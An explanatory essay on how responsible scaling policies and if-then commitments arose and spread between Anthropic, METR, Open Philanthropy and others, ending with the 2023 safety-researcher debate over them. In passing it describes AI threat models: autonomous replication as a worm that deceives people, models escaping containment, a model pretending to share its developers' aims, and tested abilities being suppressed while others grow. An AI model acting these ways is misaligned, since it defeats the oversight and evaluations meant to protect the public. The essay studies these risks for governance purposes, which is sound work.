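# How responsible scaling policies and if-then commitments spread between AI labs and nonprofit research

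## What a responsible scaling policy is, and four ways to explain its spread

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published document in which an AI developer makes the further training or release of its models conditional on safeguards that match the models' dangerous abilities. If a model becomes too dangerous for the existing safeguards, the company promises to stop until they are strong enough. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in 2024, each under a different title, and "frontier safety framework" is now the general name. "Scaling" usually means training models with more computation and data, but here it covers anything that makes them more capable, including better tools and prompts.

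The fullest early description is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It wanted every RSP to answer five questions. Which test results would mean that further scaling is unsafe? What protections does the company need to contain the risk? How will it catch early warning signs? Will it pause if it can't improve its protections quickly? And how can outsiders check that it keeps its word, including when it rewrites the policy?

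A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of that ability at which the developer must have stronger protections, called safeguards. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, and others stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and must delay training or release if it doesn't. The promise to delay is called the pause commitment. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay supporting these policies, calls the whole arrangement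 "evaluation-gated scaling".

### An if-then commitment from start to finish

Larkfield, a fictional AI company, worries that one of its models might some day do the work of an expert adviser on biological weapons, and it needs a way to decide when a model can. It borrows a threshold from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer Holden Karnofsky wrote at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The threshold concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses it if its advice gives that person a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

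Larkfield cannot test this directly, so Karnofsky describes some substitutes. The most faithful is a laboratory trial in which volunteers, some with the model and some without, attempt similar tasks on a harmless stand-in, but that takes money and months. A cheaper method starts with a human expert playing the part of a future model over a chat channel while novices work. Staff use the transcripts to find where the novices get stuck, and turn those moments into questions for a real model. Larkfield writes 200 such questions. Specialists get 80 percent of them right, and novices with a search engine get 35 percent. A low score is decent evidence that the danger is some way off, but a high score proves little, because a model could do well on the questions and still be a poor adviser.

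The score may understate the model's ability if staff prompt it lazily, so Larkfield gives experienced people the time and tools to get the best performance out of it. The company also keeps the questions private, because if they leaked onto the web, the model might memorise the answers.

Larkfield sets its alarm at 60 percent rather than 80 as a safety margin, because a model can overshoot between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold margin.

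Suppose Larkfield copies both figures and expects the real danger at 180 units of effective compute. A sixfold margin puts the alarm at 30 units. In the worst case, Larkfield tests a model at 29 units, gets a score just under 60 percent and continues scaling; the next test comes at 116 units, still short of 180. A threefold margin would put the alarm at 60 units, so a model could pass at 59 and the next test would come at 236, which is too late. The margin therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests. All of this depends on the figure of 180, which Larkfield can only guess from how scores have risen so far.

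The model scores 48 percent at 10 units and 64 percent at 40. These scores trigger Larkfield's commitment, so it now needs two safeguards. First, even determined users must reliably fail to get weapons advice from the model. To check this, the company hires outside specialists to attack its filters (red teaming) and accepts the filters only if the attackers fail. Second, the weights need strong security, since anyone who has them can remove the model's trained refusals. Karnofsky points to guidelines from RAND, a research institute, on the security needed to keep out different kinds of thieves.

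Neither safeguard is ready in time. The attackers get around the filters in two weeks, and the security team needs five more months. Under METR's version of the rule, Larkfield may not deploy the model, even to its own staff, until the filters hold. Until its security is good enough, it must also guard the weights as best it can and build no more models with such abilities. Under the stricter Carnegie Endowment version, the company should not even store the model. Five months later, the security team finishes, a new round of attacks fails, and Larkfield resumes training.

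Suppose that in the third month a rival with no such policy is close to building something just as capable. METR suggested that developers write an exception for this case, now called an escape clause, into their policies. A developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. These conditions are demanding on paper, but the company that would gain from invoking the clause also decides whether they are met.

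### Who took up the idea, and why they might have

Labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the models and write the policies. Evaluation nonprofits design and run the tests. The best known, METR, began inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. Policy institutes such as the Carnegie Endowment work out what governments might do. Funders, including Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), support much of the nonprofit work.

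Some people have worked at more than one of these organizations. Karnofsky co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, wrote about voluntary commitments at Carnegie, and then joined Anthropic to help design its RSP, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In 2023 he had also helped METR define RSPs and argue for them publicly. An idea that appears at a lab, a nonprofit, an institute and a funder within a year or so may therefore have spread in several different ways.

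On the persuasion explanation, RSPs may have spread because people found the argument for them convincing. METR's staff pitched RSPs both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If dangerous abilities appeared, tests would catch them and development would halt; if the fears were overblown, development would continue. Both groups could therefore support RSPs without agreeing on when the danger would come. METR added that writing an RSP would show a company which protections to work on first, and that voluntary policies would give regulators practices already in use to build on.

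METR's argument depends on a condition it stated itself, that the evaluations are sufficiently accurate. METR conceded that the science was very new and might not produce tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. METR and Karnofsky also held that voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run. A reader could therefore accept the logic and still reject the policies, and the explanation that the policies spread by persuasion has to allow for people who did.

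The movement explanation is that the idea spread as staff and money moved between organisations. People who had worked on RSPs took jobs elsewhere and kept working on them, or funders who liked the idea paid for organisations that would pursue it. People may have argued for RSPs all along without those arguments contributing much to their spread.

Two further explanations draw on the sociological question of why organisations in the same field become so alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) describes three processes. The first is coercion, in which an organisation conforms because of political influence or because it depends on someone else for resources. The second is imitation, in which an organisation with vague goals and uncertain technology copies a respected one because that is a safe choice. In the third, members of a profession bring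 the same training and norms to whichever organisation hires them.

The common-origin explanation is based on shared professional background. Labs and nonprofits both drew on one small community of people who already believed something like this, so the idea did not have to spread from one to the other. The pressure explanation combines coercion and imitation. Organisations adopted the idea because they had signed a public pledge or faced a law, or because competitors had adopted it. Uncertainty about how to test AI models strongly encourages imitation.

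Grants are hard to place in this scheme. DiMaggio and Powell treat dependence on another organisation's money as a source of coercion, but this section groups grants with the movement of staff because the same few funders and employers are involved in both. Pressure also need not produce identical policies. Beckert (2010) argued that the mechanisms that make organisations alike can also make them diverge, so differences between two companies' frameworks do not show that each company reached its policy independently.

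### Five tests, and how they mislead

Each explanation leads to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe.

| | Persuasion | Movement | Common origin | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the idea first? | One group; others after meeting the argument | The group that later sent staff or money | Several groups at about the same time | A leading company or a government |
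| Did adoption come before or after a job move or grant? | No particular order | After | Before | After a rival's policy, a pledge or a law |
| Did people with the same ties reject it? | Some did | Few did | Few did | Depends on who faced the pressure |
| Did people without ties accept it? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if they faced the same pressure |
| Did adopters keep it after the lab changed its mind? | Yes, unless the lab gave them good new reasons | Those who depended on the lab did not | Each decided separately | Only while the pressure lasted |

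The explanations can all be partly true, even of one person. Someone might have found the argument convincing in 2023 and brought it to a new employer in 2024. The tests are also weaker than they look.

Publication dates are a poor guide to who had an idea first. METR's description of RSPs cites Anthropic's announcement, so it came out later, but METR's staff had already been consulting with several parties on such policies by then. In a small community, drafts and conversations circulate for months before anyone publishes, so the first to publish may have gotten the idea from someone else.

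Job moves mislead in a deeper way, because people move to places they already agree with, an example of what sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrated the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. They may instead have become friends because they both loved jumping off bridges, or because they shared a thrill-seeking streak that nobody recorded. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is sensible whether or not they are friends. For the adoption of RSPs, the corresponding explanations are roughly persuasion, common origin and pressure.

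In their proof, Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden taste. Because the two are friends, Joey's taste is a clue to Ian's, which helps to predict what Ian does next. So Joey's behaviour yesterday predicts Ian's today even if Joey has no influence on him. As long as the taste is hidden, adjusting for everything on record does not remove the link, and assuming linear relationships does not help either.

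The direction of a tie doesn't settle whether people influenced each other or formed the tie because they were already similar. If Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey does not name Ian, we would expect influence to run mainly from Joey to Ian, just as we would expect an idea to move from a person's old employer to the new one. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who formed ties by similarity and never influenced each other, and in about 77 percent of 5,000 runs the estimates still leaned in the direction that real influence would have produced.

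The solution is to observe the hidden trait, which for RSPs means reading what people wrote before they changed jobs. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) announced his move from Open Philanthropy and called the new work a continuation of what he had been doing for about a year. The job did not give him the belief, though it may have given the belief a platform at Carnegie. When someone adopts an idea before moving, that is evidence against the movement explanation for the person, but it is little evidence about how the idea reached the institution that hired them.

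Hiring makes the sorting worse. Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* describes research on the theory that applicants seek out organisations that resemble them and that hiring managers prefer candidates who fit. That research is about personality, so extending it to beliefs about AI is a guess, though a plausible one.

The same theory complicates the search for people who had the ties and rejected the idea. According to the theory, people who fit badly tend to leave, so an organisation can look unanimous because its doubters now work elsewhere. When dissenters do turn up, it also matters what they rejected. Someone who opposed RSPs because they wanted an immediate halt to AI development may have accepted all the reasoning about tests and thresholds, and objected only to the idea that they were enough.

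Even outsiders who accept the idea, who seem to be the best evidence for persuasion, may be responding to shared circumstances instead. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) defines *environmental confounding* as the tendency of connected people to share surroundings that affect them all. Two companies with no staff or funders in common can still sign the same pledge. By September 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would write frameworks of this kind, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, but a signature on a joint announcement does not show whether the signer found the argument convincing. It is also difficult to show that someone has no ties, since a friend of a friend or an unsuccessful grant application leaves no public trace.

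The last test became possible when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026. An organisation that went on defending pauses was presumably not just following the lab. But a nonprofit whose staff and grants are all devoted to safety frameworks has reasons to keep promoting the idea whatever it thinks of the arguments, and one that changed its mind along with Anthropic may have been persuaded by Anthropic's new reasons. An organisation can also keep a policy without acting on it, as when a company leaves a framework on its website long after its managers have stopped consulting it. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews research on this behaviour, which sociologists call decoupling.

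## ARC Evals, Anthropic and the first policy, 2023

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then still called ARC Evals, posted its general description of such policies. The publication dates suggest that a lab invented the idea, but the people involved gave a different account of who came first that same month.

When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited METR with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. In the policy document, Anthropic (2023) wrote that METR and Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center, were still developing that framework. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design of RSPs, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. In its post, METR mentioned Anthropic's announcement only in a footnote, as one of several places where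 people were already discussing responsible scaling. The others were a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, so politicians in two countries were using the phrase before METR publicly defined it.

The earliest date anyone has given for the idea is late 2022. In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, released in late 2024, someone asks whose idea the policy was. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the answer evidently comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who remembers first discussing it with Christiano. They began with a cap that would stop scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap that the company would later lift seemed strange, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter safety measures. They also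 thought a third party should design the scheme, because companies would be less likely to adopt something that came from a competitor. Christiano worked on that while Anthropic worked on its own version.

This is Amodei's memory of a conversation two years earlier, and it contains at least one error. He recalls Christiano announcing the concept first and Anthropic following within a month or two, but the dated documents show Anthropic was a week ahead. He may have been thinking of drafts that METR had circulated privately.

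His remark about the third party also affects how much weight to give Anthropic's thanks. A company that credits someone else with a good idea usually gives up some credit itself, which makes the acknowledgment believable. But if Anthropic thought that rivals would more readily accept a framework from a nonprofit, it also had something to gain by naming one. Christiano was worried about rivals too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he argued that developers would probably push ahead with systems they could not control because others, perhaps more reckless, were building them too. A policy that only one company followed would do little to reduce that pressure.

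Even so, the credit is probably accurate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that he had collaborated with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" the basic idea. He had been working at Anthropic for over a year when he wrote this, and could easily have credited his employer instead.

In a later statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called its RSP the first policy of its kind, and Amodei made a similar claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Both claims are true of the policy, but someone who heard only these would naturally conclude that Anthropic had also come up with the framework.

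### Before September 2023

An RSP ties a consequence to the result of a test, and people had been working on the tests for longer. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper, had authors from both labs and nonprofits. Commenters on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a forum post that excerpts the co-founders' film, trace the work back to at least 2022. One had been on a team, apparently at a lab other than Anthropic, that began evaluating dangerous capabilities that summer, and credited the idea mostly to two colleagues, Beth Barnes and Jade Leung. Another recalled that Leung helped propose such evaluations in April 2022 and that Barnes started the future METR in June. These are offhand recollections, and the commenters corrected each other's dates, but both give an early role to Barnes, who went on to lead METR's team.

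The post's writer disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic's example drew other companies into this kind of safety work. He or she credits *Model evaluation for extreme risks* to Google DeepMind and thinks it came before any such race between companies. But the paper had authors from several organisations, so it is hard to credit to any one of them.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a March essay mostly about research strategy, gave the first public sign of the consequence. In one sentence, the company said it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The plan had the form of an if-then commitment but specified neither the threshold nor the standards. It fits Amodei's memory of a conversation a few months earlier, though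 it doesn't establish which of the two men contributed what.

In July several companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, and METR noted that these included testing for self-replication. A company that ran the tests would have kept that promise, whatever the results. In September Anthropic contrasted a promise to carry out red teaming with its new promise not to deploy an ASL-3 model that failed the red teaming.

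By the end of July, Karnofsky was describing most of the scheme in public, in a long interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He called the idea "standards and monitoring". Developers would test whether their systems were dangerous, and a law, an industry rule or just a shared norm would stop them from training or releasing the dangerous ones. A developer that found early signs of danger in one model would not build a bigger one. He had been advising METR, which had considered publishing what he called proto-standards. He also reminded listeners that he was married to Anthropic's president.

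The interview also explains why each company writes its own RSP. Karnofsky said that recent work had taught him how hard it would be to write a common standard. A rule such as "don't build a bigger system" would need to define "bigger". Developers can also make a model more capable with better algorithms, longer contexts, new tools or different instructions, so it is hard to specify when they must test it again. Outside auditors face a similar difficulty, since the lab knows its model's quirks far better than they do. Campaigners for farmed animals could give food companies a list of exact practices, but Karnofsky thought that nobody was ready to do this for AI. He thought it might be better to start by asking companies to outline which tests they would run and how they would know when to stop. Seven weeks later, Anthropic published such an outline.

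Before there was a policy for anyone to copy, he was counting on peer pressure to spread the idea he had helped frame. He took this from the same campaigns, where companies found it hard to hold out once a few others had given way, because they looked callous. He thought an AI lab that held out would look reckless. He also hoped for regulation eventually, but was pessimistic about getting it soon.

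### METR's five components

METR's September post specifies what other organisations should put in their policies. Its five questions are labelled limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR illustrates them with autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Criminals could use such a system as a computer worm that spreads by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software. METR thought the system might be impractical to shut down if it had even a few human helpers.

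For this danger, the limit would be a set of test results showing that a model had such abilities or might be close. The main protection would be security good enough to keep the weights from thieves, and possibly from the model itself. Evaluation would mean running the tests often enough to catch early signs. If a model gained the abilities before the security was in place, the developer's response would be to confine the model to extremely secure settings, stop further development, or both. For accountability, outsiders would need to be able to check that the developer was doing all this and to criticise it, and the developer could not change the policy hastily or in secret.

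METR went further for some abilities, suggesting that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if a model had the potential to cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of models with that potential. Adequate safeguards for such a model might depend on advances in basic science, and nobody could predict when those would come.

METR offered sample language for each component but left the thresholds and tests to the developers. This left a gap between the framework and the only existing policy, Anthropic's. A participant in the forum discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* complained that there was one real RSP, while METR's staff had a "platonic ideal" of one.

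### What Anthropic promised in version 1.0

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy separates deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which exist even if nobody uses it, since someone could steal the model or it might escape. Each AI Safety Level therefore has one set of safeguards for each kind of risk.

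| Level | Models it covers | Safeguards for having the model | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a 2018 language model or a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, refusal training, misuse detection |
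| ASL-3 | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than without the model, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state thieves are unlikely to beat and that states could beat only at significant expense | Red teaming by world-class experts, automated detection of misuse, fast repair of weaknesses |
| ASL-4 and above | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

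This scheme has a counterpart to each of METR's five components, including the most demanding, the response. If a test gave a warning and the next level's containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and assess how dangerous the model was. If the test proved too sensitive, the company could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold for that level, staff would lock down the weights at once, and a group including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them.

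Several of Anthropic's additions closed loopholes that METR's short post had not discussed. Because a thief could strip out a model's refusals, Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it could perform a dangerous task after extra work costing less than 1 percent of what the original training cost, so teaching a model to refuse would not lower its level. Anthropic also measured risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each lab could cite a rival's dangerous model as proof that its own added no risk, and the standard would fall.

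Anthropic committed to testing its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei said that available computation was growing eightfold a year. At that rate a fourfold increase takes about eight months, so between generations of models the three-month rule would often require a test first.

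Other additions concerned Anthropic's governance. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the trust every quarter and point out any deficiencies. Companies that distributed Anthropic's models would have to accept the same or similar safeguards. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, an unusual written commitment for a company and one that is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody expected a pause.

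The most precise threshold was for autonomy, where METR had advised on the tests and had already helped evaluate a model similar to Claude 2. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert between two and eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spread across unprotected machines, and another was to tamper with an open-source language model so that it insulted anyone who asked for its birthday. The model got ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once, because Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably improve a 10 percent success rate easily. A model that passed half the tasks would reach the threshold.

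Half of the five tasks means at least three, so a model could fail 47 of its 50 attempts and still reach the threshold if its three successes fell on different tasks. Anthropic was deliberately cautious here as part of its safety margin. The main text of the policy is less clear, because it describes the threshold as a "50% aggregate success rate", which a reader could take to mean 25 successes out of 50. Anthropic also called the tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change.

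The threshold for weapons was much vaguer. A model reached ASL-3 if it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic did not say how much was substantial. It planned to work this out with outside experts, starting with biology. They would first settle who might attack and how, then which abilities would help the attackers, and then which tests would reveal those abilities. Weapons are the danger people most often cite when explaining RSPs, but in September 2023 Anthropic had committed to a procedure for finding a threshold and did not yet have one. Karnofsky's later threshold for weapons advice has the kind of detail that was missing.

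Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined. It compared its approach to building an aeroplane in flight and promised to define each level before training models at the level below. This avoided guessing about systems that nobody had seen, but it also meant that Anthropic would write the strictest rules later, when it would have more to lose from them.

Version 1.0 falls furthest short of Anthropic's March plans on outside checking. In its essay, Anthropic had promised that an independent organisation would evaluate its models. Under the policy, METR advises on test design and Anthropic publishes results where possible, but external audits of the company's safety measures as a whole come up only in the tentative sketch of ASL-4. METR had asked in its post that key stakeholders be able to verify compliance. An employee or a board member could do so under version 1.0, but the public would mostly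 have to trust the company. Anthropic also kept the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments.

### What Karnofsky later said the project was for

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky described three goals he remembered having in 2023, stressing that he was speaking for himself and not for METR. One was to give developers a reason to hurry with safeguards. If a company had publicly stated that a model with ability X was unsafe without protection Y, it would be embarrassing to reach X without Y, and staff would work hard to avoid that. The promise did not have to be unbreakable for this to work. Nick Joseph of Anthropic described a similar effect to 80,000 Hours, saying that safety teams came under the same pressure as product teams because a missing safeguard could now hold up a release and its revenue.

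Karnofsky also wanted RSPs to be a testbed for regulation. Lawmakers would find it easier to require a safeguard that several large companies already used, or at least agreed was important. He hoped politicians would treat voluntary practice as a minimum if they became serious about AI risk, and thought it might be the best anyone could get if they didn't. Finally, he wanted more people to know, and agree on, whether AI was becoming dangerous. Many people were already interested in testing for dangerous abilities, and he hoped RSPs would get them to connect each ability to a specific way it could cause harm.

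He led the loosening of Anthropic's policy, and in an essay defending that change he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. His claim therefore needs checking against what people wrote at the time.

The first two goals pass easily, since METR's post had already argued for both. The pause is more complicated. METR made it one of five required components and relied on it to win over supporters of a moratorium. Anthropic committed to pausing in bold type. Readers in 2023 who concluded that METR and Anthropic meant AI development to stop under some conditions had read those documents correctly.

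But the July 2023 interview supports Karnofsky's account of his own motives. He told Wiblin that a good regime would do more than slow things down, because companies would have large commercial incentives to pass the tests. He thought that even if leading labs followed such a framework for a few years, nobody else joined and they had to drop it, an outcome he didn't want, the different incentives during those years would still have been worthwhile. The policy seems to have meant different things to the people who developed it. Karnofsky saw the threat of a pause mainly as a way to get safeguards built, while the documents presented the pause as a promise.

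### The direction of spread

By Anthropic's own account, the RSP framework came from METR, and Anthropic turned it into a policy. But the idea did not simply spread from a nonprofit to a lab. If Amodei's memory is right, the head of a lab was in the conversation where the idea began. Some of the work on dangerous-capability tests also seems to have started inside labs before METR existed, and Anthropic announced a conditional limit six months before METR published anything about RSPs.

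Common origin therefore fits the beginning better than the other explanations. Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky all worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they were in touch with one another or with one another's organisations. The movement of staff explains little here, since Anthropic got advice from METR and did not have to hire anyone from it to get the framework. METR stayed outside Anthropic, as Amodei remembered wanting. On the day Anthropic published its policy, METR announced that it would leave the Alignment Research Center and become a separate organisation.

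Persuasion also played a limited role. The single cap became a series of thresholds because someone noticed a flaw in the first idea, and Karnofsky gave up on a common standard after looking at the details. These arguments changed the design, but everyone in the conversation already thought AI might be catastrophic. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well the case for RSPs would persuade people who did not think so.

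Anthropic contributed something METR could not by adopting such a policy as an AI company. In its announcement, it said it hoped other labs would adopt the system and start a "race to the top", in which they competed to solve safety problems. Amodei later claimed that this had happened, since the three most prominent AI companies all had such a policy within months. Anthropic's example may therefore have spread to other labs, even though METR did not get the idea from Anthropic.

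METR thought it was realistic that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that critics would then compare the policies and improve them. It also hoped that regulators would eventually hire people with experience running such policies.

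## The dispute among safety researchers, autumn 2023

The criticism that METR had hoped for came within weeks, much of it from people who already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. They argued mostly on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an index of posts on the subject, lists defences of RSPs by Evan Hubinger on 14 October, Paul Christiano on 24 October and Holden Karnofsky on 27 October. Simeon Campos attacked RSPs on 25 October, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt published a long conversation about them on 29 October, and Zvi Mowshowitz added his criticism on 5 December. Britain held its AI Safety Summit on 1 November, and Campos worried that governments would copy RSPs as they stood.

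Both sides gave their reasons in public and answered each other, so this exchange is the best direct evidence of whether the arguments for RSPs persuaded anyone.

### The case for conditional pauses

Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Before that he had spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits working on the dangers of AI. He wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* for people campaigning for a pause. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what should end it, and could campaign for RSPs that contain that condition. In his view, someone with no such condition really wants a permanent stop. Hubinger sympathised with that goal but did not think it was realistic yet, and he thought RSPs with thresholds that nobody could meet were the most likely way to achieve it.

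An RSP works only if its tests work, and Hubinger distinguished two kinds. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried. Hubinger thought researchers could already do this reliably if they trained the model further on the task and took enough care. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would try, and nobody knew how to test that in a model able to seize power. He therefore wanted RSPs to leave the safety evaluation for such models explicitly unspecified. Early models would pass because they were too weak to be dangerous. Before labs could scale past a model that might take over, they would have to understand its inner workings well enough to rule out that it was only pretending to share their aims. If that research failed, they could not scale further.

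The rest of his case was political. Companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so it is easier to get them to sign strict rules for models that do not exist yet. Governments are good at dealing with an industry in which most firms have accepted a standard and a few are going ahead without it. He also thought early victories bring influence, much as presidents who get one bill through Congress find the next one easier.

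Hubinger also thought it hardly mattered which dangerous abilities the tests measured, since the abilities should rise together. A commenter pointed out that this might stop being true once companies had a reason to pass the tests, because they would suppress the tested abilities while the others could keep growing. Hubinger had proposed checking the correlation directly, but a check made before companies start training against the tests is weak evidence of what happens afterwards.

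Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) starts instead from the view that AI developers were not prepared to work with very powerful systems and that, in an ideal world, the safest course would be to pause immediately. He defended continued development only because he thought the current risk was low, and only for companies with a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger. He worried that if only the West paused, chip production would continue, so development might later catch up very fast, and that some development would move to countries with laxer rules. One commenter replied that AI Impacts, a research group, had found no historical precedent for such a fast catch-up.

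Christiano guessed that a very good RSP, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. His estimate assumed more than voluntary policies. When a reader questioned it, he answered that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". He also acknowledged that a tenfold cut might leave a 1 percent risk of extinction, which people could reasonably refuse to call responsible. Greenblatt, who agreed with most of Christiano's post, started from a higher risk and expected closer to a fivefold cut, which would reduce an initial risk of 20 percent, for example, to 4 percent.

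Christiano favoured voluntary RSPs because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it less likely.

Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, supported a pause more strongly than many readers expected. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if advanced AI arrived soon on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a worldwide halt to general improvements in AI, production of the most useful chips and relevant research on algorithms, possibly for decades with small steps in between. He was unsure about more limited measures, but tentatively thought that an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, and that an executive order the next president would cancel would be bad.

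He supported RSPs because he expected too few people to back the pause he wanted. Some thought the dangers were far-fetched, while others thought safety work would keep up or that staying ahead of other countries mattered more. Like METR, he thought all of them could still accept a conditional pause. Agreeing to one condition for stopping did not rule out others, so campaigners could add more later.

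This is the purest form of the persuasion explanation, but the forum could test only half of it, because nearly everyone arguing there already feared AI. Nobody who had thought it too early to worry said that RSPs had won them over. Campos objected that Karnofsky's "robustly good compromise" was a compromise with people more optimistic than Karnofsky, given how strongly the pessimists had objected. Karnofsky agreed that he meant a compromise in that direction, because he thought compromising with people who wanted less caution was most likely to produce progress. Another commenter disliked the idea of any compromise, writing that if someone wants to kill you, you do not negotiate over how many limbs they may take.

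### Missing risk levels and the escape clause

Campos had founded SaferAI, a nonprofit, and had spent about ten months helping to write technical standards for AI. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, which he posted as simeon_c (2023), compares METR's five components with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation. Under that approach, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, reduces the ones that are too high, and reports the results to the people exposed to the risks.

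RSPs skip the first step. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, and Campos thought this left nobody able to say whether a threshold was in the right place. One of METR's examples was a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree match a specialist at making a bioweapon. The threshold gives no basis for deciding whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could. He made the same complaint about Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the world. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, an enormous difference when the outcome is a catastrophe.

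Campos anticipated the objection that nobody can calculate such a probability for AI. In the 1970s, the nuclear industry had too few accidents to give a failure rate, but it worked out estimates anyway. American reactor designs must now meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and specialists to estimate, among other things, the yearly chance that a given country would steal an ASL-3 model. He informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew, and several put the annual chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1 percent, some as high as 5 percent. Because he asked people he knew, the figures mostly reflect how alarmed his circle was.

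Campos partly conceded the limits of the comparison with reactors, saying that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a language model. A panel's risk estimate is also hard for an outsider to check, whereas anyone with access can see whether a model passed a test. But RSPs still rely on an estimate, because someone at METR or Anthropic had to judge that a model below the threshold was safe enough. Campos was right that neither organization had said how safe that was.

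Campos objected most strongly to the escape clause that METR had suggested, which he called the "white knight clause" because it lets a well-meaning company race ahead to save the world from worse ones. He argued that no company would count itself among the bad ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say that they needed to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta would say that it was preventing a concentration of power. METR had said that a company using the clause would still have to run its tests and admit to the authorities what it was doing. Campos replied that a government so inattentive that it needed a company to rescue everyone would do little with the information. He gave Anthropic some credit for adopting only a weaker version of the clause.

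Defenders often told Campos that the policies were first versions and would improve. He asked for an example of any industry whose safety rules had become ambitious within five years. The closest example he could think of was aviation, where it took decades and a long series of crashes.

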